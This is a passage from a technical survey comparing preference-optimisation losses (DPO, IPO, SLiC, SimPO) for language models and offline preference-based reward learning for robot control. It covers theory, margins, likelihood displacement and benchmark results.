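| R-DPO (DPO with a length penalty) | $\log(1+e^{-\beta z})$ | $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{-\alpha\lvert y\rvert/\beta}$ | None |
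| SimPO (simple preference optimisation) | $\log(1+e^{-(\beta z-\gamma)})$ | 1, with each log-probability divided by the response's length | None |

Agarwal and colleagues print R-DPO's exponent with a plus sign, which would favour long responses. A later version of SLiC uses the reference policy as its baseline and, according to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), amounts to DPO with a hinge loss. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that the logistic, hinge and squared losses all come from ordinary classification, and that other classification losses would give new methods.

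The losses lead to different margins. Suppose a share $p$ of annotators prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. A fully flexible policy then reaches a margin of $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ under DPO and $\tau(2p-1)$ under IPO. Under SLiC's hinge loss, the margin is $\tau$ whenever $p$ is above a half. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\tau = 5$, the margins are:

| Share preferring $y_1$ | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
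| 60% | 4.1 | 1 | 5 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4 | 5 |
| 100% | ∞ | 5 | 5 |

The last row matters most in practice. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so a policy large enough to memorise the pairs fits each preference as if it were unanimous. DPO then has no finite solution, and the margins keep growing as long as training continues. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* gives this overfitting as the reason for IPO's squared loss.

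### What the theorem assumes and proves

Agarwal and colleagues ask how close the trained policy comes to a target policy $\pi^*$, whose margins minimise the expected loss on every possible pair. For DPO with Bradley–Terry preferences, $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy under the true reward and the usual KL penalty, but other losses have different target policies.

Realisability means that the learner's policy class contains $\pi^*$. Whether this holds depends partly on the preferences, because the margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, IPO's margins add up only if A beats C 130% of the time, which is impossible. DPO's margins add up if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under the hinge loss, the margin of A over C would have to equal both $\tau$ and $2\tau$.

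The loss must also be proper, meaning that the best margin for a pair depends only on $p$. The logistic and squared losses both satisfy this, and with either one we can recover $p$ from the margin.

Coverage requires that, for every policy in the class, the mean squared error in log-probability on $\pi^*$'s responses is at most $C$ times the error on the data. Both errors ignore any shift that is the same for all responses to a prompt. The condition holds if $\pi^*$ is at most $C$ times as likely as the source of the data to produce any response, but it can also hold without this bound when responses share features.

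Finally, the expected loss must be curved around $\pi^*$, rising by at least $c/2$ times the mean squared error of the margins. The proof also assumes that no log-probability exceeds $R/4$ in absolute value, which keeps every margin between $-R$ and $R$.

If training brings the expected loss within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum, then, apart from constants,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi)\big] \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{C\varepsilon}{c}} \;+\; e^{R}\,\frac{C\varepsilon}{c}.$$

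The proof first uses curvature to show that a small excess loss implies a small error in the margins. It then uses coverage to bound the error on $\pi^*$'s responses. The factor $e^R$ enters when the proof converts errors in log-probability into a KL divergence, because the probabilities have to sum to 1. Since $\varepsilon$ typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, halving the square-root term takes 16 times as many comparisons.

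### Why the logistic loss flattens

The losses differ most in their curvature $c$, which depends on the second derivative. For the logistic loss, this derivative is $\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$ at $u = \beta z$.

| $\beta z$ | Logistic loss | Squared loss, $(\beta z-1)^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 2 |

Suppose annotators are evenly split, so the right value of $\beta z$ is 0. A policy that overshoots to 5 raises its expected logistic loss by 1.81. If the right value is 5 and the policy overshoots to 10, the loss rises by only 0.027, so training does little to correct the error. An error of 5 always raises the squared loss by 25.

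The squared loss replaces large margins, which the labels determine poorly, with bounded ones. It doesn't extract more information from the labels. The resulting policy is easier to learn, but if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, it isn't the policy that best satisfies them.

### The summarisation experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested both losses with and without the reference baseline. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human comparisons of summaries. Each run lasted 20,000 steps, with 32 pairs per step. They used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare the policy's summaries with the starting model's.

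| Loss | Baseline | Final average margin | Curvature there | Quality during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | 73.2 | 0.00066 | Peaked near 2,000 steps, then collapsed |
| Logistic | None | 72.9 | 0.00068 | Peaked near 2,000 steps, then collapsed |
| Squared (IPO) | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | 4.7 | 2.0 | Rose, then stayed stable |
| Squared | None | 4.9 | 2.0 | Rose, then stayed stable at a slightly lower level |

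The curvature is measured per unit of $\beta z$. The best $\beta$ for the logistic loss was 0.1, so a margin of 73 gives $\beta z = 7.3$, where the loss curve is flat. The results fit the theory well, since the logistic loss did not hold the margins down.

However, the test covers only one task, one model and three values of $\beta$ (0.1, 0.5 and 1), and the best value for the logistic loss was at the edge of that range. The learning rate rose for the first 2,000 steps and then stayed at its maximum. The logistic runs peaked just as the learning rate reached that maximum, so a lower rate might have delayed the collapse. Both losses improved the policy at a similar speed early on, so a team that saved checkpoints and picked the best would probably see a much smaller difference than the final results suggest.

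### Why DPO and IPO can still fail

This positive result seems to conflict with Song and colleagues' proof that both DPO and IPO can fail when the data cover only some responses. In their three-response example, moving 10% of the probability to a response that the reference policy never gives doesn't change the loss, no matter how curved the loss function is.

In their benchmark, Song and colleagues subtract the KL divergence between the trained policy and the reference policy, $\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is infinite here. Agarwal and colleagues instead measure $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi)$, which is only 0.1 because the trained policy still gives each of $\pi^*$'s responses about 90% as often as $\pi^*$ does. This measure stays small even if the new response is nonsense.

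The assumptions differ too. With no excess loss, Agarwal and colleagues' bound would be zero, not 0.1, so their assumptions must exclude the example. They do so by limiting log-probabilities, which forces $\pi^*$ to give every response a probability of at least $e^{-R/4}$. If the team measures coverage by probability ratios, the data source must then give every response a probability of at least $e^{-R/4}/C$. No policy's ratio to such a source can exceed $Ce^{R/4}$, so here single-policy coverage implies all-policy coverage, which Song and colleagues also say DPO needs.

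For text, this makes the guarantee empty under either loss. By the count in the discussion of coverage, at least one 100-token response always has a log-probability below −1,080, so $R$ must exceed 4,300. The margins of 73 and 5 in the experiment are averages over one batch, so they don't bound the margin for every response. The theorem still helps explain why one loss is more stable than another.

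### Choosing the baseline

The baseline $\mu$ changes the optimal policy, even though it doesn't appear in the bound. Under the logistic loss and Bradley–Terry preferences, the optimal policy is $\pi^* \propto \mu\,e^{r/\beta}$. Without a baseline, a response's probability depends only on its reward, so nothing keeps the policy close to the fluent text that the reference model produces.

The effect of dropping the baseline depends on $\beta$. In the earlier example, two responses have reference probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the rarer one scores a point higher. With $\beta = 1$, dropping the baseline raises the rarer response's target probability from 23% to 73%. With $\beta = 0.1$, that probability is above 99.9% with or without the baseline. This may be one reason why the baseline made little difference to the logistic runs. Another possible reason is that every run also had a weak KL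 penalty towards the reference policy, so even the runs without a baseline still depended on it to some extent.

The reference baseline also creates a trade-off when the reference policy is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove that, under mild assumptions, a broad class of losses including DPO and IPO can't improve the policy where it is poor without making it worse where it is ideal. When the policy equals the reference, every margin is zero whatever people prefer, and moving the policy away from the reference can almost always lower the loss.

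Suppose the reference policy gives two responses 73% and 27% of the time, matching how often people prefer each. DPO with $\beta = 1$ raises the first to 88%. That is a mistake if the policy should reflect the spread of opinion, as Hu and colleagues assume, but an improvement if it should give the more popular response more often.

Dropping the baseline saves memory because training no longer needs a second model. Unless memory is the main constraint, the reference policy is the better default baseline. It performed slightly but consistently better with the squared loss, and its target policy has a clear meaning.

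### When both likelihoods fall

The loss depends on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. If the preferred response's log-probability drops from −20 to −30 and the rejected one's drops from −22 to −60, the gap grows from 2 to 30, but the preferred response becomes about 22,000 times less likely. Agarwal and colleagues saw both log-probabilities fall sharply under the logistic loss and mildly under the squared loss.

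Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and trace it to similarity between the two responses. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing the token's vector with an internal summary of the text so far. Training on a pair moves that summary along the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two vectors are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and moving in the remaining direction may raise another token's score more than the preferred token's.

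A one-dimensional example shows how this can reverse the meaning. Let the vectors for "Yes", "No" and "Never" be 1, −1 and −2. Training on a preference for "No" over "Never" moves the summary by $-1-(-2) = +1$ times the step size. A step of 1 raises the score of "Yes" by 1 and lowers the scores of "No" and "Never" by 1 and 2. The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened as intended, but only the score of "Yes" has risen.

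Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" on one prompt at a time. On average across ten prompts, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, while that of "Yes" rose sharply. IPO gave similar results. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Displacement isn't always harmful. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to as low as 3%, but much of the lost probability went to "yes" and other spellings of the same answer. The harm is greatest when few responses are acceptable, as with refusals or maths. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* cites several studies in which DPO reduced performance on maths and reasoning.

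Two 2026 papers propose causes other than similarity. *Gradient-Gated DPO* describes a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down a rejected response also lowers the probability of alternatives and concentrates it on whatever was already most likely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues) finds a cause in the objective. It shows that the DPO loss also follows from a problem whose KL penalty applies only to responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as every response in it, all solutions to that problem reduce each dataset response to at most $1/e$, or 37%, of its reference probability. By the same calculation, the limit for the chi-squared method χPO is 57%.

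Their alternative, SquaredPO, does not force this decrease. It keeps the logistic loss but replaces $\log t$ with $(\log t)/t$, where $t$ is the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the starting model's.

| Passes through the data | DPO | χPO | SquaredPO |
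|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO mostly kept preferred responses from becoming steadily less likely, but it barely improved on the starting model, so the experiment is better evidence that SquaredPO is safe than that it helps. Under DPO, 99.6% of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first pass kept becoming less likely in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

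A team can detect displacement early by tracking $\log \pi(y_w\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$ for individual preferred responses, since the average can hide a few extreme falls. If this log ratio falls steadily while margins keep growing, the team has reason to read fresh samples from the policy, because only then can it see whether the lost probability went to good responses.

Razin and colleagues also provide a check that a team can run before training. Let $h^+$ and $h^-$ be the sums of the model's internal summaries over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. Their similarity score is

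$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle h^+, h^-\rangle - \|h^+\|^2,$$

and pairs with high scores contribute most to displacement. In the refusal experiment, removing those pairs prevented the harm more effectively than adding a supervised loss did.

### Dividing by length

DPO sums log ratios over the tokens in a response, so long responses produce large values. If a policy makes every token 1% more probable, a 300-token response gains about 3 nats and a 100-token response gains about 1. The margin then favours the longer response by about 2 nats, although the change per token is the same in both.

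Length normalisation divides each sum by the number of tokens. *AlphaPO* (2025) traces the idea to ORPO, which combines supervised and preference training, and credits normalisation with much of SimPO's success on AlpacaEval 2.0. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes LN-DPO, a version that normalises but keeps the reference baseline. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, uses LN-DPO with $\beta = 5$.

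That value looks large only because the scale has changed. For a 50-token response, it has the same effect as an ordinary $\beta$ of 0.1, and for a 500-token response, the same effect as 0.01. Long responses can therefore move further from the reference in total. The policy that fits Bradley–Terry preferences exactly also changes, to

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\lvert y\rvert\,(r(x,y)+c(x))/\beta\big).$$

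With length normalisation, the reward counts once per token, so the resulting policy no longer maximises the usual objective of reward minus a KL penalty. Agarwal and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case either. Normalisation is a practical correction for length bias, most useful when preferred and rejected responses differ a lot in length.

### Do the losses differ when other things are equal?

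The broadest recent comparison is *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), which trained Qwen 2.5 models with different losses but the same code and data. The scores below are accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Supervised training on correct solutions | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% |
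| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 85.8% |

IPO beat DPO in the two smaller models and lost to it in the largest, so the squared loss has no consistent advantage here. SimPO went from worst to best as model size increased. Li attributes part of that reversal to formatting, since the 7-billion-parameter SimPO model was unusually reliable at giving answers in the form the marking program expected. On MATH, a harder benchmark, five methods differed by only 0.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters.

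SimPO's poor results in small models may partly reflect its settings. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, $\beta z$ reaches $\gamma$ only when the preferred response's average log-probability per token is 5 nats higher than the rejected response's, which makes its tokens typically about 150 times as probable. With *Limite 1B*'s $\beta$ of 5, a gap of 0.1 nats would be enough.

Li also trained DPO and 19 variants five times each at 1.5 billion parameters. After correction for multiple comparisons, no variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that changing the loss is worth about one point, but the test couldn't establish that, because with five runs per variant and a typical spread of about two points, it could reliably detect only differences of roughly seven or eight points. A bug in the data sampler also left 12 methods with identical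 final losses in all five runs, so it is unclear how independent those runs were.

ORPO ranked first, 4.1 points above DPO, and DPO-Positive ranked second, 3.9 points above DPO. ORPO includes a supervised loss on the preferred response, and DPO-Positive penalises any fall in that response's likelihood. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) places ORPO in the same class as SimPO, which ranked last, so the supervised loss may matter more than the form of the preference loss. On maths problems, where few answers are correct, protecting the likelihood of a correct one could plausibly add a few points.

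The choice of loss mattered most in the TL;DR experiments, where training continued well past the peak. A team that evaluates early checkpoints can therefore start with DPO and the reference baseline. If the team can't evaluate checkpoints, the squared loss is a reasonable substitute, because overtraining degraded its results much less.

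## Fixed-data preference learning in robotics and simulated control

A language model's whole response can count as a single action, so most of the theory so far could ignore how one action affects later ones. A robot arm acts many times a second, and each action changes the situation for the next one. If nobody can run the machine during training, the learner is uncertain about both the reward and what would follow any action missing from the recordings. Some of the methods below collect new comparisons from people, but none collect new behaviour from the machine.

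### What a comparison of segments reveals

In control, people usually compare two segments, which are short recordings of equal length. The reward model scores every step, and the Bradley–Terry model applies to the totals:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r(s^1_t,a^1_t) - \sum_t r(s^2_t,a^2_t)\Big),$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. The learner has to work out which steps earned the total, a problem called credit assignment. If a robot arm grasps a cup well but sets it down too hard, and that segment loses its comparison, the label doesn't show which movement was at fault. Only other comparisons, in which the same movements appear in different combinations, can separate them.

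Comparisons of equal-length segments also leave a constant in the reward undetermined, because adding the same amount to every step's reward changes both segments' totals equally. The constant is harmless if every episode has the same length, but it matters when episodes can end early. Suppose a walking robot's true reward is 1 point for each step it stays upright, and the fitted reward is 1.5 points too low at every step. The fitted reward still matches the comparisons perfectly, but staying upright for 1,000 steps now scores −500 and falling after 100 steps scores −50, so a policy that maximises the fitted total would fall as soon as it could.

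Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out what it costs to have one label per trajectory instead of a reward at every step. Their trajectories have $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and their pessimistic algorithm fits the per-step rewards and a value function together. With one numerical label per trajectory, it brings the regret down to $\varepsilon$ with a number of trajectories of order

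$$\frac{H^4\,C}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $C$ is a per-step coverage coefficient, the largest ratio, across states and actions, of how often the comparison policy takes an action in a state to how often that action appears in that state in the data.

Here is a rough argument for the fourth power. Suppose each step offers two actions whose rewards differ by $\delta$. A label for the whole trajectory can have noise of order $H$, so detecting the difference takes about $(H/\delta)^2$ trajectories. Small mistakes at all $H$ steps add up to a regret of about $H\delta$, so keeping regret to $\varepsilon$ requires $\delta = \varepsilon/H$, which gives $H^4/\varepsilon^2$. Ren and Xie prove that no method can avoid this growth in the worst case. With a reward at every step, the corresponding lower bound is of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so for 50-step trajectories, learning from a single label per trajectory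 needs about 50 times as many trajectories, ignoring constants.

Replacing the numerical label with a comparison does not change the leading rate in the upper bound, but it multiplies the bound by constants that depend on the preference model. Those constants may be large for long trajectories, whose total rewards can differ widely.

This does not contradict the earlier two-step example, in which the data held only the sequences left–right and right–left, and no number of comparisons could show which direction was better. Ren and Xie assume that one policy generated every trajectory and chose each action from the current state alone. If such a policy went left half the time at each step, it would also produce left–left and right–right, and comparing those two would show which direction was better. A dataset pooled from several operators, each with fixed habits, may not satisfy this assumption.

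Success-or-failure labels can be nearly useless when a task succeeds only if every step does. Ren and Xie prove that the number of trajectories needed can then grow like $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps, even with good coverage. For 20 steps, their bound requires more than 260,000 trajectories to bring the expected regret below 1/8, because almost every recording is a failure that doesn't show which step went wrong. Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that real robot datasets often have only labels of this kind. Labelling shorter segments makes the problem easier because each label covers fewer steps.

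### The standard procedure

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, describe a procedure that later methods also follow:

1. Cut the recorded trajectories into segments and have people compare pairs of them.
2. Fit a reward model to the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss.
3. Score every recorded step with the reward model, including steps that nobody compared.
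4. Run an offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the scored recordings.

Step 3 can use a few comparisons to label a large dataset, as in one maze task where 15 comparisons supplied the reward for a million recorded steps. The procedure also treats the fitted reward as correct, whereas Zhan and colleagues' FREEHAND evaluates each policy under the plausible reward function that gives it the lowest score.

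For step 4, Shin and colleagues mostly used advantage-weighted regression (AWR). It imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to higher returns:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\Big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\; e^{(R(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}\Big],$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the total reward recorded after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the average total from that state.

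### Benchmarks on which a constant reward is enough

If every reward is zero, all the weights in AWR equal 1 and the algorithm imitates the data. To test whether the true reward improves on this, Shin and colleagues trained policies on 17 tasks from D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets, using the true reward, a constant equal to the dataset's average reward, and zero. Each score below is the average of three runs. In the dataset names, "expert" data come from a well-trained policy, "medium" data from a partly trained one, and "random" data from one that acts at random. "Medium-replay" data come from the successive policies produced while training the "medium" policy.

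| Task | True reward | Constant | Zero | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 |
| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |
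| Merging traffic | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 |

On five of the ten running and hopping tasks, the constant or zero reward trained a better policy than the true reward did. The true reward had a clear advantage on only five of the 17 tasks. Four of these, in the last four rows of the table, used data from random behaviour or from journeys to many different goals. The fifth is a kitchen task, and its result is doubtful because the printed score is 0.3 with both the true reward and the zero reward.

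The HalfCheetah expert result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because AWR did poorly on that dataset regardless of the reward. Even with the true reward, it scored only 468, far below its 4,096 on lower-quality data.

These results change how we should read the scores of learned rewards. Shin and colleagues report these scores on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the true reward scores 100. The first column below shows the better of the constant and zero rewards, converted to the same scale. The other columns show policies trained on a learned reward, with the compared pairs chosen either at random or because an ensemble of reward models disagreed about them.

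| Task | Best constant or zero reward | Learned, random pairs | Learned, disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 13 | 78 | 94 |
| Medium maze | −11 | 72 | 86 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 80 | 96 | 114 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 97 | 102 | 103 |
| Hopper, medium | 104 | 90 | 94 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 108 | 98 | 98 |

In the mazes, policies trained on a handful of comparisons performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. In hopper, preference learning reached high scores of 94 and 98, but training with a constant reward scored higher.

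The clearest evidence that a policy can learn from preferences comes from tasks that the recordings never show. One author's comparisons taught a point robot to circle a maze anticlockwise, using recordings of it travelling between random places. No recording contained a full circuit, so the policy had to join pieces of different journeys. Six volunteers also taught the robot to circle. In the medium maze, policies trained on volunteers' comparisons scored 123, compared with 135 for the true reward. In a pole-balancing task with 1,000 random recordings, the trained policy kept the pole up and in view for an average of 111 of 200 steps, compared with 23 in the data.

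### Why wrong rewards can produce good policies

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) show in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline training can produce a good policy even when the reward is reversed. They trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms and four kinds of reward: the true reward, zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign flipped. The table shows results for ATAC, which trains the policy against a pessimistic estimate of its value. A score of 100 is roughly expert level.

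| Dataset | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

Part of the explanation is pessimism about the dynamics. Offline algorithms give a low value to situations that the data don't cover, which also lowers the value of earlier actions that lead there. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising whatever reward it has while staying within the recorded states and actions for the whole episode. They call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct.

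The data also matter because recordings of a hopping robot stop when it falls, so the long recordings are the ones in which it hopped well. Suppose an episode can last 1,000 steps, the negated reward is −1 for each upright step, and a pessimistic algorithm assigns −2 to each step outside the data. Staying upright scores −1,000. Falling after 200 steps scores −1,800, with −200 from the recorded steps and −1,600 from the remaining 800. The policy therefore stays upright, even though the reward penalizes each upright step. If steps outside the data were assigned −0.5 instead, falling would score −600 and the policy would fall.

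Training with a wrong reward still selects among the policies that stay within the data, so it is harmless only if nearly all of those policies are good. This holds for expert data and for data in which failed episodes end early. HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate quality. On the HalfCheetah medium-expert data, which mix good and mediocre running, every wrong reward did worse than plain imitation. On the hopper's medium-replay data, which are also varied, the true reward led by at least 24 points.

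Robot-arm tasks can have the same helpful bias if success ends the recording, because the algorithm treats success as a state the arm can stay in forever. On a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward, 88% with zero reward and 92% with the negated reward, while imitation succeeded 58% of the time. On a hand-insertion task, however, zero reward lowered ATAC's success rate from 80% to 36%.

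Two details of the experiments make wrong rewards look better than they would in practice. Li and colleagues tuned each algorithm's settings separately for each reward using true scores, which a team without the true reward could not do. For the hopper and walker, they also removed the final steps in which the robot falls, since otherwise falling would count as staying within the data. On the hopper's random data, the zero reward scored 22.6 and the true reward scored 5.6. With the same steps removed, the true reward scored 18.8, so the removal explains most of the difference.

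The survival instinct complicates the earlier advice to seek good coverage. Broad data allow a better policy when the reward is accurate, but they also leave more bad policies that training could select when the reward is inaccurate. If a team expects its reward model to be poor, recordings of competent, safe operation may be better than varied ones. The bias can also be harmful if recordings tend to stop just when the machine does what the user wants, because pessimism may then steer the policy away from that behaviour even when the reward is correct.

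### Baselines for judging a learned reward

A good policy is therefore weak evidence of a good reward model. To isolate what the comparisons contributed, a team should run the same algorithm on the same recordings with a zero reward, a constant reward and random rewards, and should also test plain imitation. The useful figure is the share of the available gain that the learned reward achieved:

$$\frac{\text{learned reward} - \text{best uninformative reward}}{\text{true reward} - \text{best uninformative reward}}.$$

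In the small maze above, this share is 93% for disputed pairs. On the hopper's medium data, the denominator is negative, so the task can't test reward learning with that algorithm.

The baselines have different effects when episodes vary in length. As Shin and colleagues note, a positive constant reward makes AWR favour long episodes and a negative one makes it favour short ones, so even a constant can carry information about the task. Random rewards between 0 and 1 act much like a positive constant because they average 0.5. A zero reward doesn't directly favour either length, and the negated reward is the harshest test.

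Li and colleagues suggest a related measure of how much a dataset helps by itself. They divide the best achievable score by the gap between that score and the worst score from a zero, random or negated reward. If the best score is 100 and the worst score with a wrong reward is still 90, the measure is 10, a sign that the dataset is a poor test of rewards.

### Restricting the policy to recorded actions

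Reward models and predictions of an action's consequences are both least reliable for actions that are not in the data. AWR addresses both problems by training only on recorded actions. PRC, from Xu and colleagues, first fits a standard reward model and then limits reinforcement learning to actions that the data support. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions. None of these restrictions prevents the policy from combining recorded actions in a new order, as the circling robot did.

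The choice of algorithm can matter more than the reward. On the hopper's medium-replay data without the falls, Li and colleagues scored 99.4 using ATAC with the true reward, but only 4.4 using CQL and 6.1 using implicit Q-learning (IQL), which also learns only from recorded actions. Replacing the true reward with random rewards lowered ATAC's score by only 22 points. Removing the falls exaggerates the difference between algorithms, probably because it made CQL and IQL unstable. With the falls included, the scores under the true reward were 101.5 for ATAC, 79.7 for CQL and 61.0 for IQL.

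The algorithm also affects which comparisons seem most useful. Shin and colleagues measured the reward model's uncertainty in two ways when choosing pairs. Training several models worked better with AWR, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single model, worked better with CQL. A query rule tuned with one algorithm may therefore work poorly with another.

### Choosing which segments to compare

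Labels are scarce in control, so researchers have put much effort into choosing which pairs to label. The simplest active rule picks the pair on which an ensemble of reward models is most evenly split. In Shin and colleagues' results above, this rule beat random selection by about 15 points in both mazes and by 18 on HalfCheetah's random data, in means over three runs. When Shin and colleagues used an average that gives less weight to extreme runs, the advantages shrank to 7 points in the small maze, 1 in the medium maze and 2 on HalfCheetah.

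Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, argue that this rule wastes questions on parts of the task that a good policy would never visit. OPRIDE trains several reward models and then a value function $V_i$ for each, which predicts how much total reward will follow. It asks about the pair of trajectories that maximises

$$\big|\,(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)) - (V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2))\,\big|.$$

If one value function gives the trajectories 10 and 4 and another gives them 5 and 9, the expression equals 10, and a label would help to decide between the two functions. If the second function gives 5 and −1 instead, the functions differ by the same amount on both trajectories, so the expression is zero and a label would not help to decide between them.

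OPRIDE also reduces the discount factor, the weight on future reward, at the steps where the value functions disagree most. Discount factors between 0.7 and 0.8 worked well. Using 0.8 at those steps and the usual 0.99 elsewhere lowers the predicted future reward at those steps by about a fifth, which is mildly pessimistic when rewards are positive.

The theory behind OPRIDE separates the error due to limited recorded trajectories from the error due to limited labelled comparisons. Each error shrinks with the square root of its own sample size, so extra trajectories cannot make up for too few comparisons. The guarantee applies to an idealised version of the method.

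OPRIDE used only ten comparisons per task and averaged 67 over ten tasks from Meta-World, a robot-arm benchmark. (The paper reports an average of 65.3, but its ten scores average 67.3.) The best earlier method, information-directed reward learning (IDRL), averaged 57. On six maze tasks with a four-legged robot, the gap was only 4 points. Yang and colleagues also ran a zero-reward baseline on some tasks, and its results change how the comparison should be interpreted. In the table, OPRL is Shin and colleagues' method with disputed pairs, and Preference Transformer is a reward model that takes a segment's history into account.

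| Task | Zero reward | OPRL | Preference Transformer | IDRL | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 57.5 | 10.6 | 16.7 | 30.7 | 59.1 |
| Push around a wall | 81.9 | 7.4 | 74.8 | 89.2 | 102.2 |
| Soccer | 33.3 | 34.3 | 51.3 | 44.3 | 45.4 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 73.0 | 78.5 |

On the push task, all three earlier methods did much worse than using no reward, and OPRIDE's lead over that baseline was within the noise. A reward fitted to ten badly chosen comparisons can therefore be worse than none. On the sweeping task, however, the comparisons OPRIDE chose raised the score by almost 50 points.

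An ablation supports OPRIDE's query rule. Over seven tasks with the same discount adjustment, the average score was 83 with OPRIDE's pairs, 58 with random pairs and 57 with disputed pairs. The largest gain over random pairs was on peg insertion, where the score rose from 14 to 79.

Another option is to have people compare simulated trajectories instead of recorded ones. Sim-OPRL, from Pace and colleagues, learns a model of the dynamics from the recordings and uses it to simulate the trajectories. It chooses those that would be informative about the best policy, and it is pessimistic where the data don't support the model. The comparisons aren't limited to sequences in the dataset, but their usefulness depends on how accurate the simulation is. The method is most attractive when the recordings are good enough to predict the dynamics but contain few segments worth comparing.

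Zhou and Biyik instead improved how the reward model's uncertainty is estimated. Their method, PreferenceEKF, keeps a probability distribution over 200 combinations of the network's weights and updates it after each label with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. It then selects the question whose answer should be most informative about those weights. They compared it with four other ways of estimating uncertainty on 12 D4RL tasks, using 60 questions per task and simulated labels, roughly 5% to 15% of them wrong.

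PreferenceEKF predicted held-out preferences better than ensembles, dropout and a Laplace approximation, and about as well as a sampling method that took over 60 times as long. Choosing questions actively rather than at random improved prediction substantially for ensembles but only slightly for PreferenceEKF, and the gain for PreferenceEKF was not statistically significant.

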